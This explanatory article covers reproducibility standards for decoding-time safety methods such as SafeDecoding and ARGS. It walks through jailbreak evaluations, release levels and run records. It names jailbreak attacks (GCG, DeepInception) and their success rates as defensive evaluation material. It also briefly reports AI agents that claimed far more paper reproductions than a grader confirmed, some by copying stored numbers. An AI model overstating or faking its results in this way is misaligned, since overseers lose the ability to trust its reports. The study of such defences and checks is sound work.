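# Reproducibility standards for experiments on decoding-time safety methods

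## Decoding-time safety methods and what it means to reproduce a result

Decoding-time safety methods make a language model's output safer by changing how the model selects words as it generates text, without changing its trained weights. The more common approach is to train the model further on examples of safe behaviour, which is expensive and must be repeated for each new model. Researchers who propose a decoding-time method usually test it by giving a model harmful prompts, with and without the method, and reporting how often the model complies. Reproducibility standards concern what these researchers should release with their results, such as code, models, settings, prompts and outputs, so that others can check the results or compare methods fairly.

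### How a language model generates text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. A decoding rule then picks one token to add to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next position. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end or the answer reaches a maximum length.

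Suppose a model has just read a harmful request and can start its answer with only three tokens: "Sure" with probability 0.70, "Sorry" with 0.20 and "As" with 0.10. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so the answer begins with "Sure". Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about one answer in five begins with "Sorry". Temperature divides the logits before softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "Sure" to about 0.91, while temperatures above 1 bring the probabilities closer together. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so a p of 0.85 keeps "Sure" and "Sorry" and excludes "As".

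The same model can therefore refuse or comply with the same prompt depending on the decoding rule. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) builds on a related observation about Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, under a jailbreak attack, which is a prompt written to get compliance where the model would normally refuse. "Sure" dominated as the first token, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", the usual openings of a refusal, were still among the top candidates. Changing which candidate is selected may therefore be enough to produce a refusal.

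### Three families of method

The base model is the language model that the safety method is applied to, and an auxiliary model is any other model that the method uses during generation. Many papers use the broader term "inference-time alignment", which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes as controlling a frozen model at decode time.

One family mixes the probabilities of two models. Next to the base model runs an expert, an auxiliary model that somebody has trained to refuse harmful requests, and the method computes a new probability for each candidate token:

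P = b + α(e − b)

Here b is the base model's probability for the token, e is the expert's, and α sets the strength of the expert's influence. SafeDecoding applies this formula to the opening tokens of an answer. Continuing the invented example, suppose the expert gives 0.50 to "Sure", 0.40 to "Sorry" and 0.10 to "As". With α at 1, the result is the expert's distribution, and greedy decoding still picks "Sure". With α at 3, the value that Xu and colleagues used, "Sure" falls to 0.10 and "Sorry" rises to 0.80. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (Shen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) calls the formula an interpolation, and its own method keeps α between 0 and 1. With α at 3, however, the formula extrapolates well beyond the expert's distribution.

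A second approach brings in a reward model, which reads a text and returns one number for how good the text is by human preferences. *ARGS* (2024) uses it at every token. The algorithm takes the k tokens that the base model rates highest, gets a reward for the text with each of them added, and picks the token v with the highest

score(v) = LM(v | x) + w · reward

where LM(v | x) is the base model's score for v after the text x, and w is the weight of the reward. That means k reward calculations for every token of the answer. It is also not obvious how much the reward is worth at that stage: Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, point out that ordinary reward models learned to judge complete responses, and here they have to judge half a sentence.

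Other methods work on longer stretches of text instead of single tokens. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes best-of-N as a method in which the base model writes N complete answers and a reward model selects the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling keeps drawing answers until one clears a threshold. Both methods can discard many complete answers, and Li and colleagues try to reduce this waste by accepting or rejecting short segments as the model generates them. In RAIN (2023), the base model evaluates its own output, and the evaluation guides a generation process that can rewind partway through an answer and take another path.

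### Where the boundary runs

Some cases don't fit the definition neatly. A workable test is whether the procedure intervenes between the prompt and the finished text without changing the base model's weights.

A system prompt, the text that a developer places ahead of the user's message, fails this test. Self-Reminder, which Xu and colleagues compared with their own method, adds text telling the model to behave responsibly. This changes the probabilities, perhaps a lot, but only by changing the input. The model and the decoding rule stay the same. Shen and colleagues, however, count methods that prompt the model to examine itself among inference-time safety mechanisms. Researchers need to report the system prompt in either case, since Xu and colleagues note that it can significantly affect both attack and defence.

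A filter that checks the finished answer and replaces it with a stock refusal is also not a decoding-time method. It is a close case because best-of-N, which does qualify, also evaluates finished answers. But best-of-N chooses among texts that the base model generated, while the filter plays no part in generation. If the filter makes the model try again, the procedure is rejection sampling, which is a decoding-time method.

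Methods that edit internal activations are harder to classify. They alter the hidden states, the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way to its logits. On a strict reading, this changes the token probabilities but not the decoding rule that picks the tokens. It still makes sense to include these methods, because they act during generation and leave the weights unchanged, and Shen and colleagues list several of them under decoding-time alignment. One of these, SafeInfer, would qualify anyway because of its second phase. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) describes a first phase that adds a safety vector to the hidden state and a second that combines the output distributions of different models.

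Some methods need a second model that has been trained beforehand. SafeDecoding's expert is a fine-tuned copy of the base model, so the method does not fit Li and colleagues' description of decoding-time alignment as "training-free". *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) assumes a small model that already has safety training and uses it to steer a larger one; the two must share a vocabulary but need not come from the same family. Both count as decoding-time methods because the base model stays frozen. Xu and colleagues also have evidence that SafeDecoding's decoding step contributes to the result. When they ran the expert alone in the Vicuna tests, it scored 3.46 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, against 6.63 for the mixture of expert and base model and 6.70 for the undefended model.

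### Judges and rates

A judge, which may be a person, a list of keywords or another model, decides which responses count as harmful. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test prompts for which the judge finds that the response complies. Xu and colleagues calculated ASR with a keyword list, counting a response as safe if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". They also had GPT-4 rate each response from 1 (no harm) to 5 (extreme harm). Researchers dispute what ASR measures.

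A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so ASR means little without a measure of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Shen and colleagues test for over-refusal with XSTest and FalseReject, two collections of benign prompts that look sensitive. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, a filter that has the model check its own answer cut the ASR of Llama2 under one attack from 32% to 12%, but it also lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 6.38 to 1.31, apparently because it kept flagging harmless answers.

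### Three checks and the words for them

Someone who doubts a published ASR can rerun the original code, reimplement the method from its description, or test the claim under new conditions, such as a different model or attack.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, defines three relevant terms in *Artifact Review and Badging*. Repeatability means that researchers can get their own result again. Reproducibility means that an independent group can get the same result using the authors' artifacts (their code, scripts and data), and replicability means that the group can do so using artifacts it developed completely independently. None of these terms quite fits a test under new conditions. The closest term is generalizability, which the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines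 as the extent to which results apply in other contexts or populations.

Until 2020, ACM used "reproduced" and "replicated" the other way round. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) announced the swap, which applies to badges from mid-May of that year. ACM did not change documents that already had badges. "Results Reproduced" on a 2019 paper therefore means that somebody obtained the results without the authors' artifacts, while on a 2021 paper it means that somebody obtained them with those artifacts. The archived page for the old scheme, ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), now uses the new sense in its list of definitions and the old one in its description of the badges.

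| Check | ACM since 2020 | ACM, 2016 to 2020 | National Academies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others rerun the authors' code | reproducibility | replicability | reproducibility |
| Others reimplement the method | replicability | reproducibility | replicability, if they also collect new data |
| Others change the conditions | no separate term | no separate term | generalizability |

The terminology was inconsistent before ACM introduced its badges. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, traces "reproducible research" to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, whose group at Stanford wanted colleagues to be able to rebuild a paper's figures with a single command. The first work she found that swapped "reproducible" and "replicable" was a 2009 contribution to a machine learning workshop. She lists publications that follow each usage, and others that make no distinction. Plesser (2018),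 in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, recommends two terms from Goodman and colleagues, "methods reproducibility" for repeating the same procedures and "results reproducibility" for getting the same results in an independent study. Snelleman, Hoos and Gundersen (2026), in *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, instead use one broad definition, under which a result is reproducible if independent investigators can draw the same conclusions from the documentation, whether or not the code is the same. Because these terms are used in so many senses, the verbs "rerun" and "reimplement" are safer.

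### What each check would establish

Xu and colleagues report that the success rate of an attack called GCG on Vicuna-7B fell from 100% to 4%. They used 50 prompts, so the number of harmful responses fell from 50 to 2.

A rerun would show whether the original code, models and prompts give 2 out of 50, and would expose an error in the results table or a missing file. How closely the results must match is a matter of judgement. The National Academies expect near-bitwise agreement in many reruns, whereas ACM asks for agreement within a tolerance suited to the kind of experiment, so long as the main claims stand. With 50 prompts, one response changes the rate by two percentage points, so a rerun that gave 6% would hardly count against the claim.

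A rerun doesn't test whether the code does what the paper describes, but a reimplementation does. If a second team writes its own version from the text and sees a similar fall, the method as described produced it, not some accident in the original program. A failure is harder to interpret, because the description may be incomplete, the second team may have misread it, or the original result may be wrong. ARGS shows how small a gap in the description can be. Its pseudocode writes the base model's term as LM(v | x), which a reader could take for a probability, while *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* describes the same term as the raw logits. Because the reward is added to this term, the two readings give the reward quite different influence at the same w. David Donoho and colleagues, whom Barba quotes, argued that nobody can resolve such a discrepancy unless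 both sides have released their code and data.

Reimplementation also takes far more work than running existing code. Snelleman and colleagues discuss an earlier project that covered the 30 most cited AI studies and found an average reproducibility rate of 50.0%. Of the 22 studies it attempted to reproduce, 14 reached the limit of 40 working hours.

Experiments under new conditions test whether the method lowers attack success in general. Xu and colleagues report some of these. With Guanaco, another open model, the ASR under GCG fell from 98% to 18%, a smaller but still large drop. With Dolphin, an "uncensored" model, and an attack called DeepInception, the ASR stayed at 100% and the average harm score rose from 3.04 to 3.60. This is perhaps to be expected, since the method amplifies refusals and Dolphin has little tendency to refuse. The 4% for Vicuna can still be correct, but the Dolphin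 result shows that it does not depend on the method alone.

### A reproducible result can be wrong

The keyword judge can count a harmful response as safe because it contains a refusal phrase like "I cannot". Xu and colleagues acknowledge that in 31 of 250 responses, the model first refused a harmful request and then complied with it.

Their figures for Guanaco under DeepInception suggest that keyword matching can miss many harmful responses. With SafeDecoding the ASR was only 2%, but GPT-4 gave the responses an average harm score of 2.54. If it had rated 98% of them harmless, the average could not have exceeded 1.08. So GPT-4 must have rated a large share of the responses harmful even though they contained a refusal phrase from the keyword list, either because the model refused and then complied or because the phrase appeared for some other reason. GPT-4 may have been too severe, but the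 two measures cannot both be right about how many responses were harmful. The claim about Vicuna holds up better. Its average harm score over 50 responses was 1.12, so at most six can have scored above 1.

Rerunning the code would not reveal the problem with the 2% figure, because it would apply the same keyword list to the same responses and produce 2% again. A team that reimplemented the whole method but copied the refusal phrases from the paper's appendix would probably get a similar figure.

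## Releasing the method: code, weights and auxiliary models

To rerun an experiment, a team needs the original program and every model it loads, while reimplementing the method requires a description complete enough to write that program again. SafeDecoding is a useful example of how much this takes because much of its record is public. Xu and colleagues presented it in August 2024 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They tested it on five open models from 2023 with about seven billion parameters each, and their paper links to the code. Those models are now old and the results are a poor guide to current ones, but a second team would face the same gaps in the description with any base model.

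### SafeDecoding step by step

The expert model must be trained before decoding can start. Xu and colleagues collected 36 harmful queries in 18 categories and had the base model answer each one twice, with a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9 to vary the refusals. They kept only the answers that GPT-4 judged to explicitly reject the query, which left at most 72 pairs of query and refusal. They then fine-tuned the base model on these pairs with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. Training took less than a minute per model.

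During generation, both models receive the same text and compute probabilities for the next token. The algorithm takes the k most probable tokens from each model and keeps those that appear on both lists, using the smallest k that leaves at least c tokens. If c is 5 and the models' top five lists share only three tokens, it tries the top six, the top seven and so on. It then calculates a value for each remaining token with the formula introduced earlier, P = b + α(e − b), scales these values to add up to one, and picks a token. It does this for the first m tokens only, after which the base model completes the answer by ordinary decoding.

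Xu and colleagues use the base model's list to keep answers to harmless questions varied and good, and the expert's list to bring in refusals. They steer only the opening tokens because these strongly affect whether an answer complies, and because steering every token could make the model too cautious and slow it down. In the main experiments, c is 5, α is 3 and m is 2, so the expert influences two tokens per answer, and everything the method achieves depends on how the program picks them.

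### What happens to negative values

Suppose five tokens appear on both lists and, for simplicity, hold all of the probability in both models. "Sure" has a probability of 0.80 under the base model and 0.10 under the expert, which gives 0.80 + 3 × (0.10 − 0.80) = −1.30. "Sorry" has 0.05 under the base model and 0.75 under the expert, which gives 0.05 + 3 × (0.75 − 0.05) = 2.15. Neither result can be a probability, and dividing by the total doesn't change them because the five values already add up to one.

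P will often fall below zero. This happens whenever e is less than (α − 1)/α times b, which for α = 3 means less than two thirds of b, and the tokens that the method is meant to suppress are the most likely to meet that condition. In the earlier example, "Sure" had values of 0.70 and 0.50, which kept it just above the threshold. When α is between 0 and 1, as in the method of Shen and colleagues, P cannot be negative.

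So a program needs a rule for negative values, and several are plausible. It could set them to zero and rescale the rest, put all the values through softmax, or add 1.30 to every value so that the lowest becomes zero and then rescale. The last three columns of the table give the resulting probabilities.

| Token | b | e | P with α = 3 | Negatives set to zero | Softmax | Shifted up by 1.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
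| Sure | 0.80 | 0.10 | −1.30 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Sorry | 0.05 | 0.75 | 2.15 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| I | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| As | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| The | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Xu and colleagues write in their main text that they normalise the values, but they don't give the rule there or in their appendices on the experimental set-up and further results, so a reader has to look for it in the code.

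Nobody would notice the gap with greedy decoding, because "Sorry" has the highest value under every rule in the table and before any normalisation. Two teams could program different rules, get the same token at every position and conclude that they had implemented the same method.

The programs give different results under sampling. "Sorry" opens 92% of answers under one rule and 46% under another. With softmax, about one in 44 answers opens with "Sure", which the other two rules exclude. The shift gives "The" a probability of 0.17, although neither model assigned it more than 0.03.

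Xu and colleagues used greedy decoding as the "normal" strategy for the rest of the answer. They don't say how they picked the first two tokens, though greedy decoding is the natural reading. They also tried top-p sampling on Vicuna and found that attack success rose with p. They attributed this to the program sampling harmful tokens that the method had attenuated. Their explanation doesn't settle whether they set negative values to zero. Doing so would rule out "Sure" if its value were negative, but a token that the expert disfavours only slightly keeps a positive value under any of these rules and can still be sampled.

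Xu and colleagues ran their main experiments with c set to 5, but they describe the results as insensitive to c only from 7 upward. (Their values for α and m are right at the lower end of the stable range.) Attack success fell as c rose towards that range, so using 5 probably didn't make the method look better than a stable value would have. Still, a second team can't assume that c doesn't matter, and it should check whether the released program really uses 5.

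### Why the expert has to be released too

Xu and colleagues describe the expert's training in unusual detail, but a team that followed their description would still end up with a different expert. They give their GPT-4 prompt and nine training settings, including a batch size of 1, two passes over the data and a learning rate of 0.002.

Someone who repeated the training would probably get a different expert, partly because the refusals were sampled randomly and the base model would write different ones the second time. The filter may also be unavailable. GPT-4-0613 decided which answers counted as refusals, and it runs on OpenAI's servers, so outsiders cannot keep a copy and OpenAI can withdraw it. With at most 72 pairs in the training set, the expert's weights change at most 144 times, and a noticeable share of the data would change if the filter judged half a dozen answers differently.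 Xu and colleagues give the maximum size of the set but not how many pairs passed the filter for each base model. To get any refusals from Dolphin, the uncensored model, they had to write a special system prompt.

It is less clear how much a different expert would change the results. Xu and colleagues warn against training the expert on public datasets, because this tends to shift the probabilities of the first few tokens. The two models' lists then diverge, and the tokens they still share may be ungrammatical or meaningless. This suggests that the method is quite sensitive to its expert. But they also trained a "universal" expert on refusals from several models and compared it with the original experts on three base models under four attacks. The ASR differed by at most four percentage points, or two responses out of 50, in each of the twelve comparisons.

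A team that retrained the expert carefully would therefore probably see similar rates. But if it found 14% under the GCG attack on Vicuna, where Xu and colleagues found 4%, the new expert would be one more possible cause of the difference, on top of those that already make a failed reimplementation hard to interpret. With the original weights, the team could rule out the expert. The training pairs let others inspect what the filter kept and give them a starting point for building an expert for a new base model. Both are easy to release here, since the LoRA weights are far smaller than the model they modify.

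Authors should also release any auxiliary model, because two teams that run ARGS with different reward models are in effect running different methods. If the auxiliary model is available only through a company's interface, the authors can't release it and can at most publish the outputs they received.

### Levels of release

The table lists ways to release a method, from least to most complete. Each row also includes everything in the rows above it.

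| Released | Check it permits | What others must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | reimplementation, with guesses | order of steps, special cases, auxiliary models |
| Pseudocode | reimplementation, with fewer guesses | whatever the pseudocode omits, auxiliary models |
| Code | comparison of program and paper; rerun with retrained auxiliary models | auxiliary models, software versions |
| Weights | rerun with the same models | software versions |
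| Pinned dependencies | rerun with the same software | installation, hardware |
| Container | rerun without installation | suitable hardware |

Pseudocode for SafeDecoding would have settled the rule for negative values, if the authors had thought to include it. Authors leave out of a description what they consider obvious. Code always contains such a rule, because the program has to handle −1.30 in some way. Releasing code also lets others find errors that no description would mention. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) reports attack success rates up to 28% higher on some models after corrections to the implementation, with the same weights, data and attack algorithm.

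Pinned dependencies list the exact version of every software library that a program uses. Without them, a program that ran in 2024 may crash in 2026 or, worse, run with different default settings. Xu and colleagues give the version of the library from which they took system prompts (fschat 0.2.20), but their appendix mentions the training library, trl, without a version. Even a complete list works only while the old versions remain available and run on the new machine. A container avoids most of these problems by packing the program, its libraries and the surrounding system files into one unit, but it still needs a compatible processor and a graphics card with enough memory.

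The table ranks items by how useful they are for rerunning an experiment. A container that holds only compiled programs would let anyone repeat the result, but it wouldn't show how the method works. A precise description would be more useful to someone writing an independent version. A team that has to read the original code to learn the method may also copy the code's mistakes.

Nearly everything in the table is useful for testing a method under new conditions. A team trying SafeDecoding on a current model, for example, can reuse the decoding code but has to train a new expert model. For that it needs the 36 queries, the filter, the training script and the old weights.

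### How often released code works

Recent studies have tried to measure what such releases achieve, although none of those discussed here examines decoding-time safety methods separately. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports the project on 30 highly cited AI papers that Snelleman and colleagues discuss. The researchers took papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016 and did not contact the authors. Seven of the 22 papers they attempted came with code and data, and they reproduced six of these at least in part (86%). Of the 15 that came with data only, they reproduced five (33%). To their surprise, problems with the code, such as poor documentation, missing parts and uncertainty about the version, had no clear link with failure, whereas poor documentation of the data did.

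The gap between 86% and 33% is large, but the higher figure comes from only seven papers, and one more failure would have lowered it to 71%. Authors who share code may also be more careful in other ways. Gundersen and colleagues cite a study by Arvan, Pina and Parde, who tried to reproduce eight language-processing papers using open code and data and succeeded with 25%.

In a larger and more recent test, *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four AI agents the same 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, they chose one result in advance, usually from the least demanding experiment that supports the central claim, and allowed generous computing time. Another language model then graded the logs and outputs, ignoring the agent's own claims. This precaution was necessary because, in 400 attempts, the agents claimed 128 reproductions and the grader confirmed 73.

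| What the authors released | Share of NeurIPS 2025 papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 33% | 41% (14 of 34) |
| Code and data, no weights | 44% | 27% (9 of 33) |
| Data, no code | 13% | 15% (5 of 33) |

The shares come from an automated classification of 687 papers. The remaining 10% had no experiments or depended on material that outsiders could not get. Salunkhe and colleagues also excluded papers that needed a paid or closed service, so the success rates don't cover methods that use a hosted auxiliary model.

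These figures support releasing code more firmly than releasing weights. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent overall, the fall from 41% with everything released to 12% without code is too large to be chance. The fall from 41% to 27% without weights could well be chance, and the other three agents did about equally well with and without them. Weights still have a benefit that the success rate doesn't capture. Agents that had to train the model themselves more often ran the right experiment but got a result outside the permitted margin, in 37 of 132 attempts compared with 24 of 136 when they had the weights. For SafeDecoding, releasing the original expert would prevent this ambiguous outcome.

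The 41% isn't a reliable estimate of the share of released code that works. Each agent had one attempt per paper, Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, and no human tried the same papers on the same machines. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) shows how much results depend on the agent. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex each worked through the material for 54 social science papers three times. Claude got between 92.6% and 94.5% of the tasks right, and GPT-5.3-Codex between 58.4% and 65.3%. Both had the same papers, so most of GPT-5.3-Codex's failures can't have been the fault of the original authors. A failed run therefore doesn't prove that the code is broken, although Claude's high success rate may not carry over to machine-learning experiments, which are usually much heavier than social science analyses.

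The failures are more informative about what authors should release. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* suggests that the main obstacle may be a brittle software environment rather than the logic of the analysis. In the tests by Salunkhe and colleagues, 24 of the 400 attempts failed mainly because the agent could not build the software, in several cases because a library had no prebuilt version for the processors in use. Pinned dependencies would not have helped there, and a container built for another type of processor probably wouldn't have either. In another 38 attempts, the agent measured the wrong released file or model. For seven papers, a setting in the released configuration file or model description differed from the one in the paper, as it would in a SafeDecoding program with c set to 7.

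Authors can explain some of these discrepancies when asked. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) tested this on the 36 papers at the STAI-X 2026 conference. The authors filled in a checklist that stated, for each table and figure, which command produces it, how long it runs and how closely the numbers should match. An agent then checked 133 tables and figures, of which 48 passed and 85 failed. For 68 of the failures, it found no reason to ask the authors for anything, because a check can also fail when data is restricted or a run is too long for the budget. For ten papers, human reviewers approved a total of 20 requests to the authors about missing implementations, crashes and differences between code and paper. The reviewers closed all 20 after the authors responded, although in some cases nobody had verified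 the full result.

AlphaXiv and Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, ran a much bigger exercise with less control over each check. Hugging Face's guide for participating agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, sets the goal of reproducing the major claims of every paper at that year's ICML conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (2026) that 1,221 people and their agents examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. They verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and fully reproduced 266 papers, about 12%. They disputed or rejected at least one claim in 23% of the papers, and independent teams reached conflicting results on 242. Some of the rejections were wrong. Dong and colleagues recount that the organisers withdrew one after finding that the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

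Some problems can be found without running the code. *ReproRepo* (2026) covers 1,149 machine-learning papers and uses complaints posted on the GitHub pages of their code as a record of what blocks reproduction. The best agent in the study read the paper and the code, without executing it, and found at least one problem related to a user's complaint in about 90% of the papers. It was less good at locating the exact spot. This result does not show how common such problems are, but authors could run a similar check before they publish.

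A program that runs without errors and prints the published number may still prove very little because, as Dong and colleagues point out, a script can rebuild a table from saved results without repeating the experiment. For SafeDecoding, such a script would read stored verdicts on 50 responses and print 4%, which would check the division but not the method. Salunkhe and colleagues found a similar problem with agents, nine of whose attempts ended in a number copied from the released files. To tell a repeated experiment from a copied result, an outsider needs a record of the run that produced the number, and authors release these records far less often than code. Among the AI research systems surveyed in *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), 83% come with code, but only 38% come with execution logs and random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices.

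## Recording the configuration of each run

A run's configuration is the full set of choices made for it, including the model version, prompt format, decoding settings, software and hardware. Releasing the code does not determine these choices, because most programs let the user set them and use defaults for any left unset. These choices can change a result a great deal. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an older open model with two published scores, 63.7 and 48.8, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The difference came from the evaluation packages, the programs that put the questions to the model and mark its answers.

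A results table has no room for all these choices, so researchers can put them in a run record, a machine-readable file that lists the configuration of one run and points to its outputs. Gaps are easier to spot if the record groups its fields by whether they change the method, the text the model sees, or the arithmetic.

### Fields that change the method

The record should include every adjustable parameter of the method. For SafeDecoding, these are α, m and c, along with the expert's weights and the rule for negative values. The record should also include the decoding rule that runs alongside the method, because it picks every token after the first two. Xu and colleagues designed SafeDecoding to work with greedy decoding, top-k, top-p or beam search, so α, m and c alone don't specify how the program produced most of the answer.

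The decoding rule matters even more in some methods, such as best-of-N. Best-of-N needs sampling, because greedy decoding would produce the same answer N times and leave the reward model nothing to choose between. Temperature controls how much the N answers differ, so a reader who knows only N has little idea how strong the method was.

### Fields that change the text

A chat model is trained on conversations in a particular format, with markers that show where each turn begins. The chat template adds these markers to the user's message. A small error in the template could weaken SafeDecoding considerably. If the template omits the marker that opens the model's turn, the model may generate that marker itself, and the expert would then guide two tokens of formatting instead of the first words of the answer.

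The system prompt can differ between models in the same experiment. Xu and colleagues gave Llama2 a prompt that asks for safe answers without harmful content. Their Vicuna prompt describes only a helpful and polite assistant, and Falcon had no system prompt. Without any defence, GCG succeeded on 32% of prompts with Llama2 and 100% with Vicuna, and some of that difference may come from the system prompts. Added text can have an effect of this size, since Self-Reminder cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 100% to 42%. Comparing one model with and without SafeDecoding is still fair if the system prompt was the same both times.

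Programs also limit the length of the prompt and cut off whatever doesn't fit. In *SafetyRepro*, a study of how evaluation settings affect comparisons between models, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) used a program that by default allowed 2,048 tokens and cut longer prompts at the end. Some prompts began with several worked examples and had the test question last, so the program removed the question without crashing, and the model answered without having seen it. The team changed the setting to cut from the beginning, which removes the first examples instead, and ran everything again. Individual scores moved by up to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new version contained seven other corrections, including one to the code that extracts the model's answers, so truncation doesn't explain every change.

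The same error would be easy to miss in a safety test, because a model that never receives the harmful request gives a harmless answer and the defence appears to work.

A limit on answer length can hide harmful output. When a model with SafeDecoding refused first and then complied, a limit of 20 or 30 tokens might have cut off the compliance and left GPT-4 to rate only the refusal. Researchers can set the limit in the program or request it in the prompt. The record should state which they did, because a request also changes the model's input.

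### Fields that change the arithmetic

Two programs can load the same model, give it the same text and still compute different probabilities. One reason is that they may use different numerical precision. Models often run with 16-bit numbers, but quantisation rounds the weights to fewer bits, often four, so that a model fits on a smaller graphics card.

Li and colleagues ran 54 combinations of model, test and settings at both 4-bit (NF4) and 16-bit (BF16) precision. Half of the scores differed by 1.7 percentage points or less between the two, and only five differed by more than five points. The largest change was on XSTest, which tests for over-refusal, where Yi-1.5-9B scored 70.5% with 4-bit weights and 49.8% with 16-bit weights. The three models ranked in the same order in 17 of 18 cases. Quantisation usually made little difference, but nobody could have predicted the 20-point change on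 XSTest from the other scores.

SafeDecoding might be more sensitive to precision than ordinary decoding. With α at 3, the formula for P becomes 3e − 2b, where e and b are the probabilities that the expert and base models give a token, so an error of 0.01 in each can shift P by up to 0.05. This does not necessarily change more answers, because the formula also tends to widen the gap between a refusal and a compliant opening, but it would matter when two tokens have almost the same P. The record should give the precision of both models, since a team might quantise the base model to save memory and keep the expert's LoRA weights at 16 bits.

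The other fields in this group are the inference engine (the software that runs the model), its version, the batch size (how many prompts it processes together) and the graphics card. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a sum, and all of these fields can affect that order. The difference is usually harmless, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one greedy decoding picks, and everything after that token can change too. Some variation between runs can remain even when all these fields are fixed.

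### A run record for SafeDecoding

The record below describes the run that produced the 4% Xu and colleagues report for Vicuna-7B under GCG. The run identifier and output file name are made up, and the other values come from the paper. A null marks information missing from the main text and the appendices on the set-up and further results.

```json
{
  "run_id": "vicuna-gcg-safedecoding-01",
  "base_model": {"name": "Vicuna-7B", "revision": null},
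  "method": {
    "name": "SafeDecoding",
    "code_commit": null,
    "alpha": 3,
    "m": 2,
    "c": 5,
    "rule_for_negative_values": null,
    "choice_of_first_m_tokens": null,
    "choice_of_later_tokens": "greedy",
    "expert": {"type": "LoRA, rank 16, alpha 64", "weights_hash": null}
  },
  "text": {
    "prompts": "GCG, 50 AdvBench queries, made for Vicuna-7B",
    "prompts_revision": null,
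    "chat_template": "shown in an example only",
    "system_prompt": "Vicuna prompt, fschat 0.2.20",
    "max_prompt_tokens": null,
    "truncation_side": null,
    "max_response_tokens": null
  },
  "arithmetic": {
    "precision": null,
    "quantisation": null,
    "engine": null,
    "engine_version": null,
    "batch_size": null,
    "graphics_card": null
  },
  "outputs": "vicuna-gcg-safedecoding-01.jsonl",
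  "scores": {
    "attack_success_rate": {"value": 0.04, "n": 50, "judge": "refusal phrases"},
    "mean_harm_score": {"value": 1.12, "n": 50, "judge": "GPT-4"}
  }
}
```

Fifteen fields are null, including everything under "arithmetic". Even the name of the base model is ambiguous, because Vicuna-7B came out in several versions during 2023 and the later ones build on Llama 2 instead of the original LLaMA. The released code may supply some of the missing values, but it only shows the defaults, and the authors may have used other settings for this run.

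It is safer to have the program write the record after it has filled in every default, because researchers who write it later are likely to put down the settings they intended to use. In the truncation case, they would probably have remembered the limit of 2,048 tokens but not thought about which end the program cut.

Researchers can use the shared format that Batzner and colleagues propose, also in JSON, with one record per run and an optional companion file for the individual prompts, answers and scores. It has fields for who ran the evaluation, how they accessed the model, which generation settings they used and what each score means, including whether lower is better. If a setting is unknown, the record marks it as absent so that nobody mistakes it for the default. Every run gets its own identifier, even when its settings match those of another run, because the two may differ in some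 unrecorded way. By May 2026, the public collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 tests, with results that originally came in 31 formats.

The shared format requires less detail than a safety experiment needs. Under the field lists in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a record must include the version of the evaluation package, but "unknown" is accepted, and the version of the inference engine is optional. Batzner and colleagues keep the requirements low so that the collection can include old results with incomplete settings. Researchers reporting a new experiment can fill in every field, but they would also have to add α, m, c and the expert, probably under additional details, because the common fields describe models and tests.

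### Linking table cells to records

Each cell in a results table should link to one record. The main table by Xu and colleagues has 128 cells, for two models, eight sets of prompts and eight conditions (seven defences and no defence). A cell holds both an ASR and a harm score, and these can share a record because both describe the same responses. Three of the links might look like this, with invented record names:

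| Table cell | ASR | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, GCG, no defence | 100% | vicuna-gcg-none-01 |
| Vicuna, GCG, SafeDecoding | 4% | vicuna-gcg-safedecoding-01 |
| Vicuna, DeepInception, SafeDecoding | 0% | vicuna-deepinception-safedecoding-01 |

To check the fall from 100% to 4%, a reader can compare the first two files. The "text" and "arithmetic" parts should be the same in both. If they aren't, something other than SafeDecoding may have contributed to the fall. A cell that shows the average of several runs can link to a record that lists them.

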